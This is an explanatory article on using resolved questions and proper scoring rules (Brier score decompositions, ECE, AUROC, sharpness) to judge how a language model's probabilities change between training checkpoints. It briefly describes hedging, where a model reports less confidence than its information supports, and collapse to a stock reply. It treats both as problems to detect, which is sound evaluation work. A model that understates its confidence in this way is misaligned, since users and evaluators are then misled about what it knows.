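# Calibration Gains, Hedging and Mode Collapse: Using Resolved Outcomes to Judge How a Language Model's Answers Change in Training

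## What can change when a model's probabilities shift during training

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program picks one. Developers train the model in stages and save copies, called checkpoints, that they can compare. A model can also attach a probability to what it writes, such as a 70% chance that an answer is right or that it will rain tomorrow. These probabilities often change between checkpoints. To judge whether a change is an improvement, researchers use resolved questions, whose true answers they know, and scores that come partly from the checking of weather forecasts.

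Suppose an evaluator asks an early checkpoint 300 yes-or-no questions about public events. The evaluator knows how every event turned out, and the training data contain none of the outcomes. The checkpoint writes "90%" for 100 of the questions. A much later checkpoint writes "60%" for all 100 of those same questions.

If a model's probabilities fall from 90% to 60% during training, it may have learned something relevant. For example, if the questions ask whether parliaments will pass certain bills by a deadline, a model that has learned how often such votes are delayed has good reason to lower its estimate. Or the model may know no more than before, but training has corrected its habit of answering 90% when its evidence supports only 60%. A less welcome possibility is hedging, in which a model reports a less confident probability than its information supports, perhaps because a grader in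 training penalized confident misses and did not reward confident hits. Some models also settle on a stock reply, and this one may now answer 60% to any question.

In all of these histories, the model's answers to the 100 questions change from 90% to 60%. The outcomes help distinguish them. If 60 of the events happened, 60% matches the outcomes and 90% was far too high; the average squared gap between probability and outcome falls from 0.33 to 0.24. If 90 happened, the gap rises from 0.09 to 0.18, and the model has either lost something it knew or now reports less than it knows. The other 200 questions help detect a stock reply. If the model used to answer 20% on some of them and now answers 60% there too, it has probably acquired a habit of answering 60%.

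New knowledge is harder to distinguish from a correction in how a model reports its confidence. A model that changes every 90% to 60% and every 20% to 35% still ranks its questions in the same order of likelihood. A model that has learned which particular bills were in trouble should rank them differently, and outcomes can show whether the new ranking is better. But a model might learn only that bills of this kind fail more often than it had assumed. If the ranking stays the same, the result looks just like a corrected exaggeration, and outcomes can't distinguish the two.

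Psychologists describe part of this with two terms from signal detection theory, which Laubrock (2026) uses in *Represented but misread*. Sensitivity is a judge's ability to tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is the judge's tendency to give one answer more readily than the other. With a language model, unlike with human judges, researchers can also test whether the information for a correct judgment is present inside the model, even though its answers may not use it. Laubrock does this by training linear probes, simple classifiers that work on the network's internal states.

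### The stages of training

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this formally as maximizing the log of the probability the model gives to each actual next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues training on example responses to instructions, which raises the probability of those responses. According to Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), SFT mostly teaches the model the form of a good answer.

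Preference tuning trains a model on judgments about which of several responses is better. Its best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method. People rank responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings. The language model then trains to score well with the reward model, usually under a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses.

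In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rather than a judge marks each of the model's own attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, right or wrong. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at one prompt and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the two correct attempts more likely and the other two less likely.

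Real pipelines mix these stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through pretraining, a "midtraining" phase on selected data, an extension to longer texts, then SFT, DPO and RLVR. Verma notes that projects built on verifiable rewards often skip preference tuning. The Allen Institute released the Olmo 3 Think checkpoints from each stage, so outsiders can test all of them on the same resolved questions, but most developers publish far less.

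The influential superficial alignment hypothesis, which Laubrock traces to work from 2023, holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that the later stages mainly teach it format and style. If that is right, a drop from 90% to 60% during the later stages more likely reflects a change in how the model reports its knowledge than a change in the knowledge itself. But the hypothesis is a claim about what usually happens, so an evaluator still has to examine the particular drop.

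### Where to read the probability

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". One way to find out how confident it is in that answer is to have it write a number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The probability the model writes is its stated confidence, which the literature also calls verbalized confidence.

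The evaluator can instead read the probability that the output layer gave to the word "Canberra". This token probability exists whether or not the model states a number. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of their probabilities, so long answers get small values merely because they are long. Many researchers therefore use the geometric mean. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) uses a variant that shows the model a candidate answer, forces a choice between "True" and "False", and reads the probability of the label for "True".

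The evaluator can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, so the confidence is 0.6. This method doesn't need access to the output layer, but it requires a full response for each sample and its values are coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), for example, draw four samples in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, so the share can only be a multiple of a quarter.

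These readouts can move separately because of how they work. A stated confidence is itself text, and its digits have token probabilities. For example, the early checkpoint might give 9 a probability of 0.52 and 6 a probability of 0.48 as the first digit, with a zero to follow in either case. If the program always takes the most likely token, it prints "90%". After a little training, the probabilities swap to 0.48 and 0.52, and it prints "60%". Merdjanovska and colleagues propose averaging over the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. In this invented case, their average would fall by only 1.2 points, from 75.6% to 74.4%, while the printed number falls by 30.

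Token probabilities depend on all the text before the answer. Kim and Kang point out that the same answer therefore gets a different probability after the question alone than after a prompt that also asks for a confidence level. Sample frequencies depend on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are picked. At temperature zero the program always picks the most likely token, so every sample should be the same, even when other tokens are almost as likely.

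A model's description of a distribution can also differ from its behavior. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the term "KNOWS/DOES split" for cases where a model can correctly write down a 70/30 distribution in one reply, yet returns the same option every time someone asks it to sample from that distribution.

An evaluator who reports a fall from 90% to 60% has to specify whether the model's stated confidence or the agreement among its sampled answers fell. If stated confidence fell while nine in ten samples still agree, the model more likely changed how it reports its confidence than how confident it is. This isn't certain, because a model can consistently repeat a wrong answer.

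### Events in the world and the model's own answers

A probability can refer to something outside the model, as in a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Whether it rains does not depend on which checkpoint made the forecast, so the outcomes are the same for every checkpoint, and so is the base rate, the share of questions that resolve YES. If it rained on 3 of 10 days, the base rate is 0.3.

Confidence in an answer is different because training can change the outcomes as well as the probabilities. Kim and Kang define it as how likely the model's own answer to a question is to be correct. Suppose an early checkpoint gets 60 of 100 trivia questions right, a later one gets 80 right, and both state 60% confidence in every answer. The base rate, which here is the share of correct answers, has risen from 0.6 to 0.8. The early checkpoint's confidence matches its accuracy, but the later checkpoint is underconfident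 by 20 percentage points even though its stated confidence is the same.

The scales also differ. A 10% chance of rain is a confident forecast of dry weather, while 10% confidence in one's own answer is nearly an admission of ignorance. For a yes-or-no question, an evaluator can convert between them, since 10% for YES is 90% confidence in NO. Open-ended questions don't allow this conversion, and a stated 60% may be far above the chance that a guess would be right.

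### Scoring probabilities against outcomes

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call a predictor calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p turn out correct. For example, it should snow on nine of every ten days for which the forecast gave a 90% chance of snow. But a model can be perfectly calibrated without helping users tell which answers to distrust, as when it gives 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right.

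That model lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that come true. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. If a model gives forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 to two events that happened, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that did not, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order (only 0.6 against 0.7 is not), so the AUROC is 0.75. Ties count as half, so a model with a single stock reply has an AUROC of 0.5, the value for no discrimination. The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving all four would leave it at 0.75.

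Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the other property. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, finds the gap between average probability and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a probability of 90% and 35 are right, then gives another 50 a probability of 60% and 30 are right. The gaps are 0.2 and zero, so the ECE is 0.1. The result depends partly on how the evaluator draws the bins. ECE can also fail to detect a stock reply, which matters for the opening case. A model that gives every event a probability of 60% gets a perfect ECE of zero if 60% of the events happen.

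It is harder to get a good Brier score in this way. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, and lower is better. The four forecasts above contribute 0.01, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.04, for a score of 0.175. Brier proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) while at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could do well on existing scores by "hedging" or "playing the system", and so might forecast something other than what they expected. His example has ten probability forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by always giving the base rate of 0.3, which scores 0.21 on the modern scale (Brier's original formula gives double). Always giving 0.2 scores 0.22. The forecasts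 in the example scored a little under 0.10, so they carried information about which days would be wet.

Brier wanted a score that would not tempt the forecaster away from an honest number, and statisticians now call such a score a proper scoring rule. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, a rule is proper if a forecaster can expect no better score from any other report than from the probability the forecaster really holds, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Let p be the probability of the event and q the number reported. The expected score is then

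p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report q appears only in the last square, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Brier scoring rule is strictly proper scoring rule* reaches the same result by setting a derivative to zero. The remaining term, p(1 − p), is the part of the error that no choice of q can remove. A similar term appears later in the decomposition of the Brier score.

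Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the absolute error as an example. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance has an expected absolute error of 0.42 if they report 70%, but only 0.30 if they report 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, where lower is also better, the same two reports have expected scores of 0.21 and 0.30, so the honest report scores better.

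A score can be used to train a model as well as to evaluate it. The pretraining objective is a logarithmic score on the next token. Gneiting and Raftery list the logarithmic score among the proper scoring rules, so pretraining rewards token probabilities that match the frequencies in the text. The plain right-or-wrong reward of RLVR does not depend on the probability a model states. A model that writes "90%" beside an answer gets the same reward as if it had written "60%", whether the answer is right or wrong.

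## Calibration and resolution: the parts of the Brier score

A training run can lower a model's Brier score by making its probabilities more accurate for the same groups of questions, or by making it better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. In the 1960s and 1970s, meteorologists evaluating human weather forecasters found ways to split the score into parts, so that they could measure the two kinds of improvement separately.

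Suppose an evaluator tests four checkpoints of one model on 200 resolved questions, 80 of which resolved YES. Checkpoint A forecasts 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.1 for the other half. In the upper half 50% of the events happened, and in the lower half 30%, so A's forecasts partly separate likelier events from less likely ones but are far too extreme. Checkpoint B forecasts 0.4 for every question. Checkpoint C divides the questions as A does but forecasts 0.5 and 0.3 for the two halves. Checkpoint D divides them differently, and forecasts 0.7 for a half in which 70% of the events happened and 0.1 for a half in which 10% did.

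| Checkpoint | Forecasts | Share that happened | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% and 30% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.5 and 0.3 | 50% and 30% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.7 and 0.1 | 70% and 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 |

B, C and D all have a better Brier score than A, and all three have an ECE of zero. But B's forecasts no longer carry any information about which events will happen, and C has only corrected the probabilities it reports. D has learned to sort the questions better. At least 20 of the questions that resolved YES must have moved from A's lower half into D's upper half, and at least 20 that resolved NO must have moved the other way. So neither a lower Brier score nor a lower ECE is enough to show that a model has learned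 anything.

### Deriving the three parts

Most researchers now use the split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Deriving it takes only school algebra.

Take a group of questions that all received the same forecast f, and let o be the share of them that happened. The group's average score is o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f². This has the same form as the expected score in the proof that the Brier score is proper, with an observed frequency in place of the forecaster's real belief, so it equals

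o(1 − o) + (f − o)².

In A's upper half, f is 0.9 and o is 0.5, which gives 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. In its lower half, the sum is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. A's Brier score is the average of these two sums, 0.33.

To cover any number of groups, let wₖ be the share of all questions that fall in group k. Then

Brier = Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ) + Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)².

The sum containing fₖ is the reliability term, the mean squared gap between forecasts and frequencies. The name is misleading, since a high value means poor calibration. A's gaps are 0.4 and 0.2, so its reliability term is half of 0.16 plus half of 0.04, or 0.10.

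The sum without fₖ depends on how far the groups still mix events that happened with events that did not. Let b be the base rate. Since the weighted frequencies wₖoₖ add up to b, two lines of algebra follow:

Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ) = b − Σ wₖoₖ²

Σ wₖ(oₖ − b)² = Σ wₖoₖ² − b².

Adding them cancels the sum of squares and leaves b − b², or b(1 − b), on the right. The mixing within groups therefore equals b(1 − b) minus the spread of the groups' frequencies around the base rate. Putting that into the formula for the score gives

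Brier = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

= reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The uncertainty term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for all four checkpoints, because they answer the same questions. A's groups have frequencies of 0.5 and 0.3, each 0.1 away from the base rate, so its resolution is 0.1² = 0.01 and its Brier score is 0.10 − 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.33. D's frequencies are each 0.3 away from the base rate, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, nine times A's.

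The forecast fₖ does not appear in the resolution term and matters only as a label that groups questions. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, points out that one could compute resolution even if the response categories were not numbers. A checkpoint that wrote "red" for A's upper half and "blue" for its lower half would also have a resolution of 0.01.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) derives the same three terms by subtracting scores. The method uses two other sets of forecasts. The recalibrated set replaces each original forecast with the frequency observed in its group, and the constant set always forecasts the base rate. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score, resolution is the constant score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the constant score. In the example, recalibrating A produces C, and the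 constant forecast is B, so A's reliability term is 0.33 − 0.23 and its resolution is 0.24 − 0.23.

Anyone who has the outcomes of similar past questions can turn A into C with a lookup table, without changing the model, but they can't turn A into D that way. Zhu and Ebert state the general rule for weather forecasts, which is that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

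The reliability and resolution terms depend on how the evaluator recalibrates. Models often give many different probabilities, so the evaluator has to group them into bins or fit a smooth curve. Using 27 years of forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the one before, Siegert obtains a reliability of 0.022 and a resolution of 0.125 from five bins, but 0.010 and 0.113 from a logistic curve. Both terms shift by about the same amount because resolution minus reliability always equals uncertainty minus the Brier score, and neither of those depends on the recalibration method.

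### Allowing for the difficulty of the questions

The uncertainty term depends on the questions and not on the forecaster. If an evaluator compares scores across different sets of questions, differences in this term can easily outweigh differences in calibration and resolution.

Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, scored a statistical model's forecasts for 384 Champions League matches. The Brier score was 0.1849 for both home wins and draws. But draws are rarer, and always forecasting their base rate of 25% would have scored 0.1875, barely worse than the model. Always forecasting the base rate of home wins would have scored 0.2458. The model's resolution was about 0.064 for home wins and 0.004 for draws, so its forecasts distinguished home wins from other results fairly well but draws hardly at all.

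Yates gives an invented case in which Brier scores rank two diagnosticians in the wrong order. The first scores 0.13 and the second 0.23, but 10% of the first one's patients have the disease, against 45% of the second's. Constant forecasts of those rates would score 0.09 and about 0.25, so only the diagnostician with the higher score did better than a constant forecast.

To allow for this, forecasters often report a skill score, the share of the uncertainty term that a forecast removes. It equals resolution minus reliability, all divided by uncertainty. On the 200 questions, A's skill is −38%, B's is zero, C's is 4% and D's is 38%.

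For events in the world, the uncertainty term is the same at every checkpoint. But when a model gives its confidence in its own answers, training can change the term by changing the model's accuracy. In the earlier trivia example, where accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and stated confidence stays at 60%, the uncertainty term falls from 0.24 to 0.16 and the reliability term rises from zero to 0.04. The Brier score therefore improves from 0.24 to 0.20, even though calibration got worse and neither checkpoint's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The improvement comes from the model learning more trivia, which accuracy already measures, and doesn't show that the model's confidence in its answers has become a better guide to whether they are right.

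Resolution also has an odd meaning for two-way factual questions, as Yates noted about quizzes that psychologists gave to people. If someone has to say whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer, and then how sure they are, perfect resolution would mean that they always know when their answer is wrong. But then they would also know the right answer, and would presumably have given it. So we shouldn't expect resolution to come near its maximum unless nearly all the answers are right.

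### Sanders's two parts and Yates's covariance form

Ten years before Murphy's paper, Sanders (1963) divided probability forecasting into two tasks, sorting occasions into categories of likelihood and then labeling each category with a number. The derivation above reaches Sanders's form before Murphy's. In Sanders's form, the Brier score is the mixing left within groups plus the reliability term. The mixing term measures how well the forecaster sorts, and lower is better. It is 0.23 for A and C, 0.24 for B and 0.15 for D.

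Sanders's form is easier to interpret because its mixing term is zero when every group contains only events that happened or only events that didn't. But this term combines the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the questions, which Murphy's form separates. A mixing term of 0.09 is impressive if the base rate is 40%, where a constant forecast gives 0.24, but at a base rate of 10% a constant forecast also gives 0.09.

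Neither form requires higher probabilities to go with more frequent events. Yates imagines a market analyst whose stocks always rise when the analyst gives a 20% chance of a rise, and never rise when the analyst gives 70%. This analyst has dreadful calibration but perfect resolution. Yates argues that a smart investor should prefer this analyst to a well-calibrated colleague, because the investor can get rich by betting against the forecasts. That's true if the investor has seen enough forecasts and outcomes to notice the reversal. Someone who trusted the forecasts would lose a great deal of money. The AUROC depends on the direction of the ranking, so it is zero here, the worst possible value.

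The covariance form, which Yates also proposed, makes direction visible. It is

Brier = b(1 − b) + variance of the forecasts + (mean forecast − b)² − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes.

The covariance equals b(1 − b) times the difference between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for events that did not. Checkpoint A's averages are 0.60 and 0.43, so its covariance is 0.04. The reversed analyst has a negative covariance. This form doesn't require grouping the forecasts, so it works on forecasts that take any value between 0 and 1. It also has a separate term for overall bias. A's forecasts average 0.5 while 40% of the events happened, which adds 0.01 to its score.

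Yates tried it on 38 people at two Michigan universities, who gave probabilities for 20 college basketball games. Home teams won 65% of the games, so a constant forecast of that rate would have scored 0.2275, and only nine people did better. The person just above the middle scored 0.2434, slightly better than a constant forecast of 50% would have. This person's forecasts averaged only 2.6 percentage points higher for home teams that won than for those that lost, and the score was respectable mainly because the person forecast cautiously. The person in last place scored 0.3686, with widely scattered forecasts that averaged higher for home teams that lost. Their Brier scores alone would show which of them did better, but not that neither could predict which home teams would win.

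The covariance form can mislead when comparing checkpoints, because covariance depends on how far apart the forecasts are as well as on how well they sort the questions. C sorts the questions exactly as A does, but covariance falls from 0.04 for A to 0.01 for C, solely because the gap between C's two forecasts is a quarter as wide. A reader could mistake that drop for a loss of knowledge.

Yates also noted a puzzle in the formula. Forecast variance adds to the score, so it seems that a forecaster should minimize it. But the only way to get it to zero is to make a constant forecast, which sets the covariance to zero as well. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, removes the puzzle by regrouping the terms. Write σF and σY for the standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes. Then

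Brier = (σF − σY)² + 2(σFσY − covariance) + (mean forecast − b)².

Hebling Vieira calls these terms variance mismatch, covariance deficit and calibration in the large. None of them can be negative, and all three are zero for a perfect forecaster, whose forecasts vary as much as the outcomes, correlate perfectly with them and have the same average.

| Checkpoint | Forecast variance | Covariance | Variance mismatch | Covariance deficit | Calibration in the large | Correlation |
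|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.312 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.152 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.036 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.61 |

The rearrangement shows what a perfect score requires, but it is a poor guide to what changed between imperfect checkpoints. B has no covariance deficit, even though its forecasts carry no information. A has the smallest variance mismatch because its exaggerated forecasts vary almost as much as the outcomes do, and correcting its overconfidence raises this term from 0.008 to 0.152. The correlation is more useful. It is the same for A and C and three times as high for D, which matches how well each of them sorts the questions.

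Later researchers have divided forecasting error in other ways, including the bias-information-noise model, which adds a term for random scatter. Murphy's form is the most convenient starting point for comparing checkpoints on the same questions, and Yates's bias term and the AUROC help check what it leaves out.

### Other proper scores

Bröcker (2018), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper score, not only the Brier score, has a three-part split for questions with any finite number of possible answers.

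The proof uses two quantities. The entropy of a probability is the score that a forecaster can expect from reporting it when it is correct. The divergence between a forecast and the true probability is the extra penalty that the forecaster can expect for reporting the wrong one. With lower scores better, Bröcker's result is

expected score = entropy of the base rate − average divergence of the base rate from the group frequencies + average divergence of the forecasts from the group frequencies.

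These are again uncertainty, resolution and reliability. For the Brier score, the divergence is the squared difference, which gives Murphy's formula. The logarithmic score is the negative log of the probability given to what happened. With natural logs, A has an uncertainty term of 0.67, a resolution term of 0.02 and a reliability term of 0.33, for a score of 0.98. B, C and D score 0.67, 0.65 and 0.47, so the order is the same as before.

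The logarithmic score penalizes extreme errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Yates preferred the Brier score because a single forecast of 100% for something that doesn't happen makes the average logarithmic score infinite, regardless of the other forecasts. A language model that writes "100%" even occasionally would soon have an infinite average.

Bröcker also uses the statistical idea of sufficiency to define when one forecaster is better informed than another, without reference to any score. One set of forecasts is sufficient for another if someone who had only the first could, with the help of random numbers, produce forecasts with the same statistical relationship to the outcomes as the second. D is better informed than C in this sense, because someone could imitate C's forecasts using only D's, but not D's using only C's. If someone swapped a random third of D's upper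 half with a random third of its lower half, about 50% of the events in the new upper half and 30% in the new lower half would have happened, as in C.

A forecaster who is better informed in this sense never has lower resolution, whichever proper score the evaluator uses. But a better-informed forecaster can still get a worse total score if its forecasts are badly calibrated. A is better informed than B, because anyone who has A's forecasts could reproduce B's by ignoring them and always writing 0.4. Yet B's Brier score is better by 0.09. A model can therefore improve its score during training by discarding information, if the forecasts it based on that information were overconfident enough.

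### Resolution is not sharpness

A confident forecaster can easily seem well informed. Statisticians call how concentrated or extreme a forecaster's probabilities are their sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that sharpness is a property of the forecasts only. An evaluator can therefore measure sharpness before knowing any outcomes, but needs the outcomes to measure resolution.

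The terms are easy to confuse because authors use them differently. Sanders called the sorting part of the Brier score sharpness, and Hebling Vieira still does. Bröcker mentions that the resolution term is also called sharpness. Here sharpness means only the spread of the forecasts, which can be measured by their variance.

For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the variance of the forecasts equals the resolution, because each forecast matches its group's frequency. C has 0.01 for both, and D has 0.09 for both. Among calibrated forecasters, the sharper one therefore knows more, which is why Gneiting and colleagues advise forecasters to maximize sharpness subject to calibration.

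Gneiting and colleagues also show why calibration isn't enough. In their simulation, a random number sets the center of each outcome's distribution. The ideal forecaster sees that number, while another doesn't and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is wider. Both pass a standard calibration check over 10,000 trials, as do two more forecasters with deliberate errors.

When a forecaster is overconfident, sharp forecasts are no longer a sign of knowledge. A's forecasts have a variance of 0.16, far more than D's, but A's resolution is only a ninth of D's. Someone who saw the forecasts without the outcomes might well think A was better informed. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of meteorologists, notes that a forecast can be sharp even if it is wrong, in which case its reliability will be poor.

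A harder case is a model whose forecasts become overconfident and more informative at the same time. Suppose further training turns C into a checkpoint that forecasts 100% for half the questions and 0% for the other half, and the events happened 60% and 20% of the time, respectively. Resolution has risen from 0.01 to 0.04 and AUROC from 0.60 to 0.71. But the reliability term has risen from zero to 0.10, so the Brier score has worsened from 0.23 to 0.30. An evaluator with only the total score would conclude that training had done harm, and it has for a user who takes the probabilities at face value. But the new checkpoint separates the events that happened from those that didn't better than C does, and after recalibration it would score 0.20.

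Exaggerating on only some questions can cancel the benefit of real knowledge. Siegert (2018), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, describes an invented forecaster who predicts equally common events with true chances of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%. The forecaster gives the correct probability for the first five kinds and 100% for the last. This error raises the reliability term to 0.034, which exceeds the resolution of 0.029, so a constant forecast of 30% would score better. These values are exact because the example specifies the true chances, but estimates from a limited set of questions would have sampling error.

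### What each kind of change does to the scores

Different changes in training affect these measures in different ways. The table assumes that the base rate stays the same, as it does for events in the world. The examples in parentheses use the four checkpoints.

| Change | Reliability term | Resolution | AUROC | Spread of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects overconfidence (A to C) | falls | same | same | narrows |
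| Corrects underconfidence | falls | same | same | widens |
| Becomes more overconfident (C to A) | rises | same | same | widens |
| Learns to sort better and stays calibrated (C to D) | stays at zero | rises | rises | widens |
| Learns to sort better but keeps overconfident forecasts (A's forecasts on D's halves) | falls | rises | rises | same |
| Hedges from a calibrated start (C's forecasts on D's halves) | rises | same | same | narrows |
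| Adopts a stock reply at the base rate (A to B) | falls to zero | falls to zero | falls to 0.5 | falls to zero |
| Adopts a stock reply elsewhere | becomes the squared distance from the base rate | falls to zero | falls to 0.5 | falls to zero |

The rows on reporting apply when the model keeps its groups distinct and in the same order. If it gives the same probability to questions it used to separate, resolution can also fall.

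Hedging and the correction of overconfidence both pull forecasts toward the middle, so an evaluator can't tell them apart from the spread alone. If training moves A's forecasts from 0.9 and 0.1 to the observed frequencies, 0.5 and 0.3, it has corrected them. If training then moves them to 0.42 and 0.38, the model is hedging. Resolution and AUROC don't change throughout, while the reliability term falls from 0.10 to zero and then rises to 0.006. Because that term squares the gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies, the evaluator also needs to check their direction, commonly with a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequencies against forecasts. The points lie along a line flatter than the diagonal if the model is overconfident, and steeper if it is hedging.

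Calibration can also improve because a model gets better at sorting the questions, even if it reports the same probabilities. Suppose a checkpoint keeps A's forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 but learns to sort the questions as D does. The reliability term falls from 0.10 to 0.02 because the model's better sorting comes closer to justifying its confidence. This example shows why Yates objected to earlier claims that calibration and resolution are independent. Better sorting usually changes both, although relabeling the forecasts can change calibration alone.

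A switch to forecasting the base rate for every question is perhaps the easiest change to mistake for progress. A model that does this has a perfect reliability term and ECE, and often a better Brier score than an overconfident predecessor. It may even deserve some credit. Yates points out that choosing the right constant takes knowledge, since a banker would come much closer than a layperson to the share of personal loans that end in default. But the model's forecasts can't show whether the network has lost the information that distinguishes one question from another or has only stopped reporting it.

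There is good evidence that training can correct how people report probabilities and do little else. Yates describes a 1980 experiment in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people feedback on their calibration and resolution while they answered factual questions. Their calibration generally improved, but their resolution stayed about the same. Yates suspected that some of the improvement might be just a general shift in the numbers people wrote down.

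*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) found much the same in an experiment with 300 novices, who judged the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous. Between two rounds of judgments, they practiced with predictions from an image classifier that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second saw well-calibrated and therefore more extreme probabilities, and a third saw only the predicted category. When they later worked without the classifier, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated than before. Its average reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Its resolution rose by 0.010, but not clearly more than in the other groups. The most likely explanation for most of the gain is that these participants learned to give less extreme answers,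 as when A turns into C.

But the researchers did not treat the resolution result as final, because two sets of judgments can have the same resolution and be useful for different decisions. For example, a checkpoint could give 100% to 40 of the 200 questions, all of which resolve YES, and 25% to the other 160, of which 40 resolve YES. Its reliability term would be zero, its resolution 0.09 and its Brier score 0.15, all the same as D's. Someone who acts only on forecasts of at least 90% could act on 40 of this checkpoint's forecasts and none of D's. Someone looking for events with at most a 15% chance would find 100 with D and none with the other checkpoint. The AUROCs differ (0.75 against D's 0.81), but they don't determine which checkpoint is better, because that depends on what the forecasts are for.

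## Comparing checkpoints on a limited set of resolved questions

The scores for checkpoints A to D came from frequencies assumed to be exact. A real evaluator may have only a few hundred resolved questions, and with so few, luck can change each part of the Brier score as much as training does. Evaluators also usually have to run the comparison themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, from GPT-5.5 to Olmo 3, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration scores.

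### Asking every checkpoint in the same way

Every checkpoint should get the same questions in the same words, with the same sampling settings, and the same program should read the answers. Even then, the program may read one checkpoint's answers more accurately than another's. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five small models multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark and marked only the first character of each reply. With four ordinary prompts, accuracy averaged 80%. With a fifth prompt, which asked for reasoning first, it fell to 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the replies now began with words like "Let" and "The". When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same replies for a final answer, accuracy rose to 76%. Training can cause the same problem, since a checkpoint that has learned to reason before it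 answers could appear to have forgotten the subject.

The evaluator also has to use the same definition of confidence for every checkpoint. Confidence in the answer "B" can be the raw probability of that token, or that probability divided by the total for all the permitted letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed ECE both ways for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The two results differed by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case one was 0.891 and the other 0.066. If training makes a model more likely to start its reply with some other word, the raw probability of every letter falls, even if the letters' relative probabilities stay the same.

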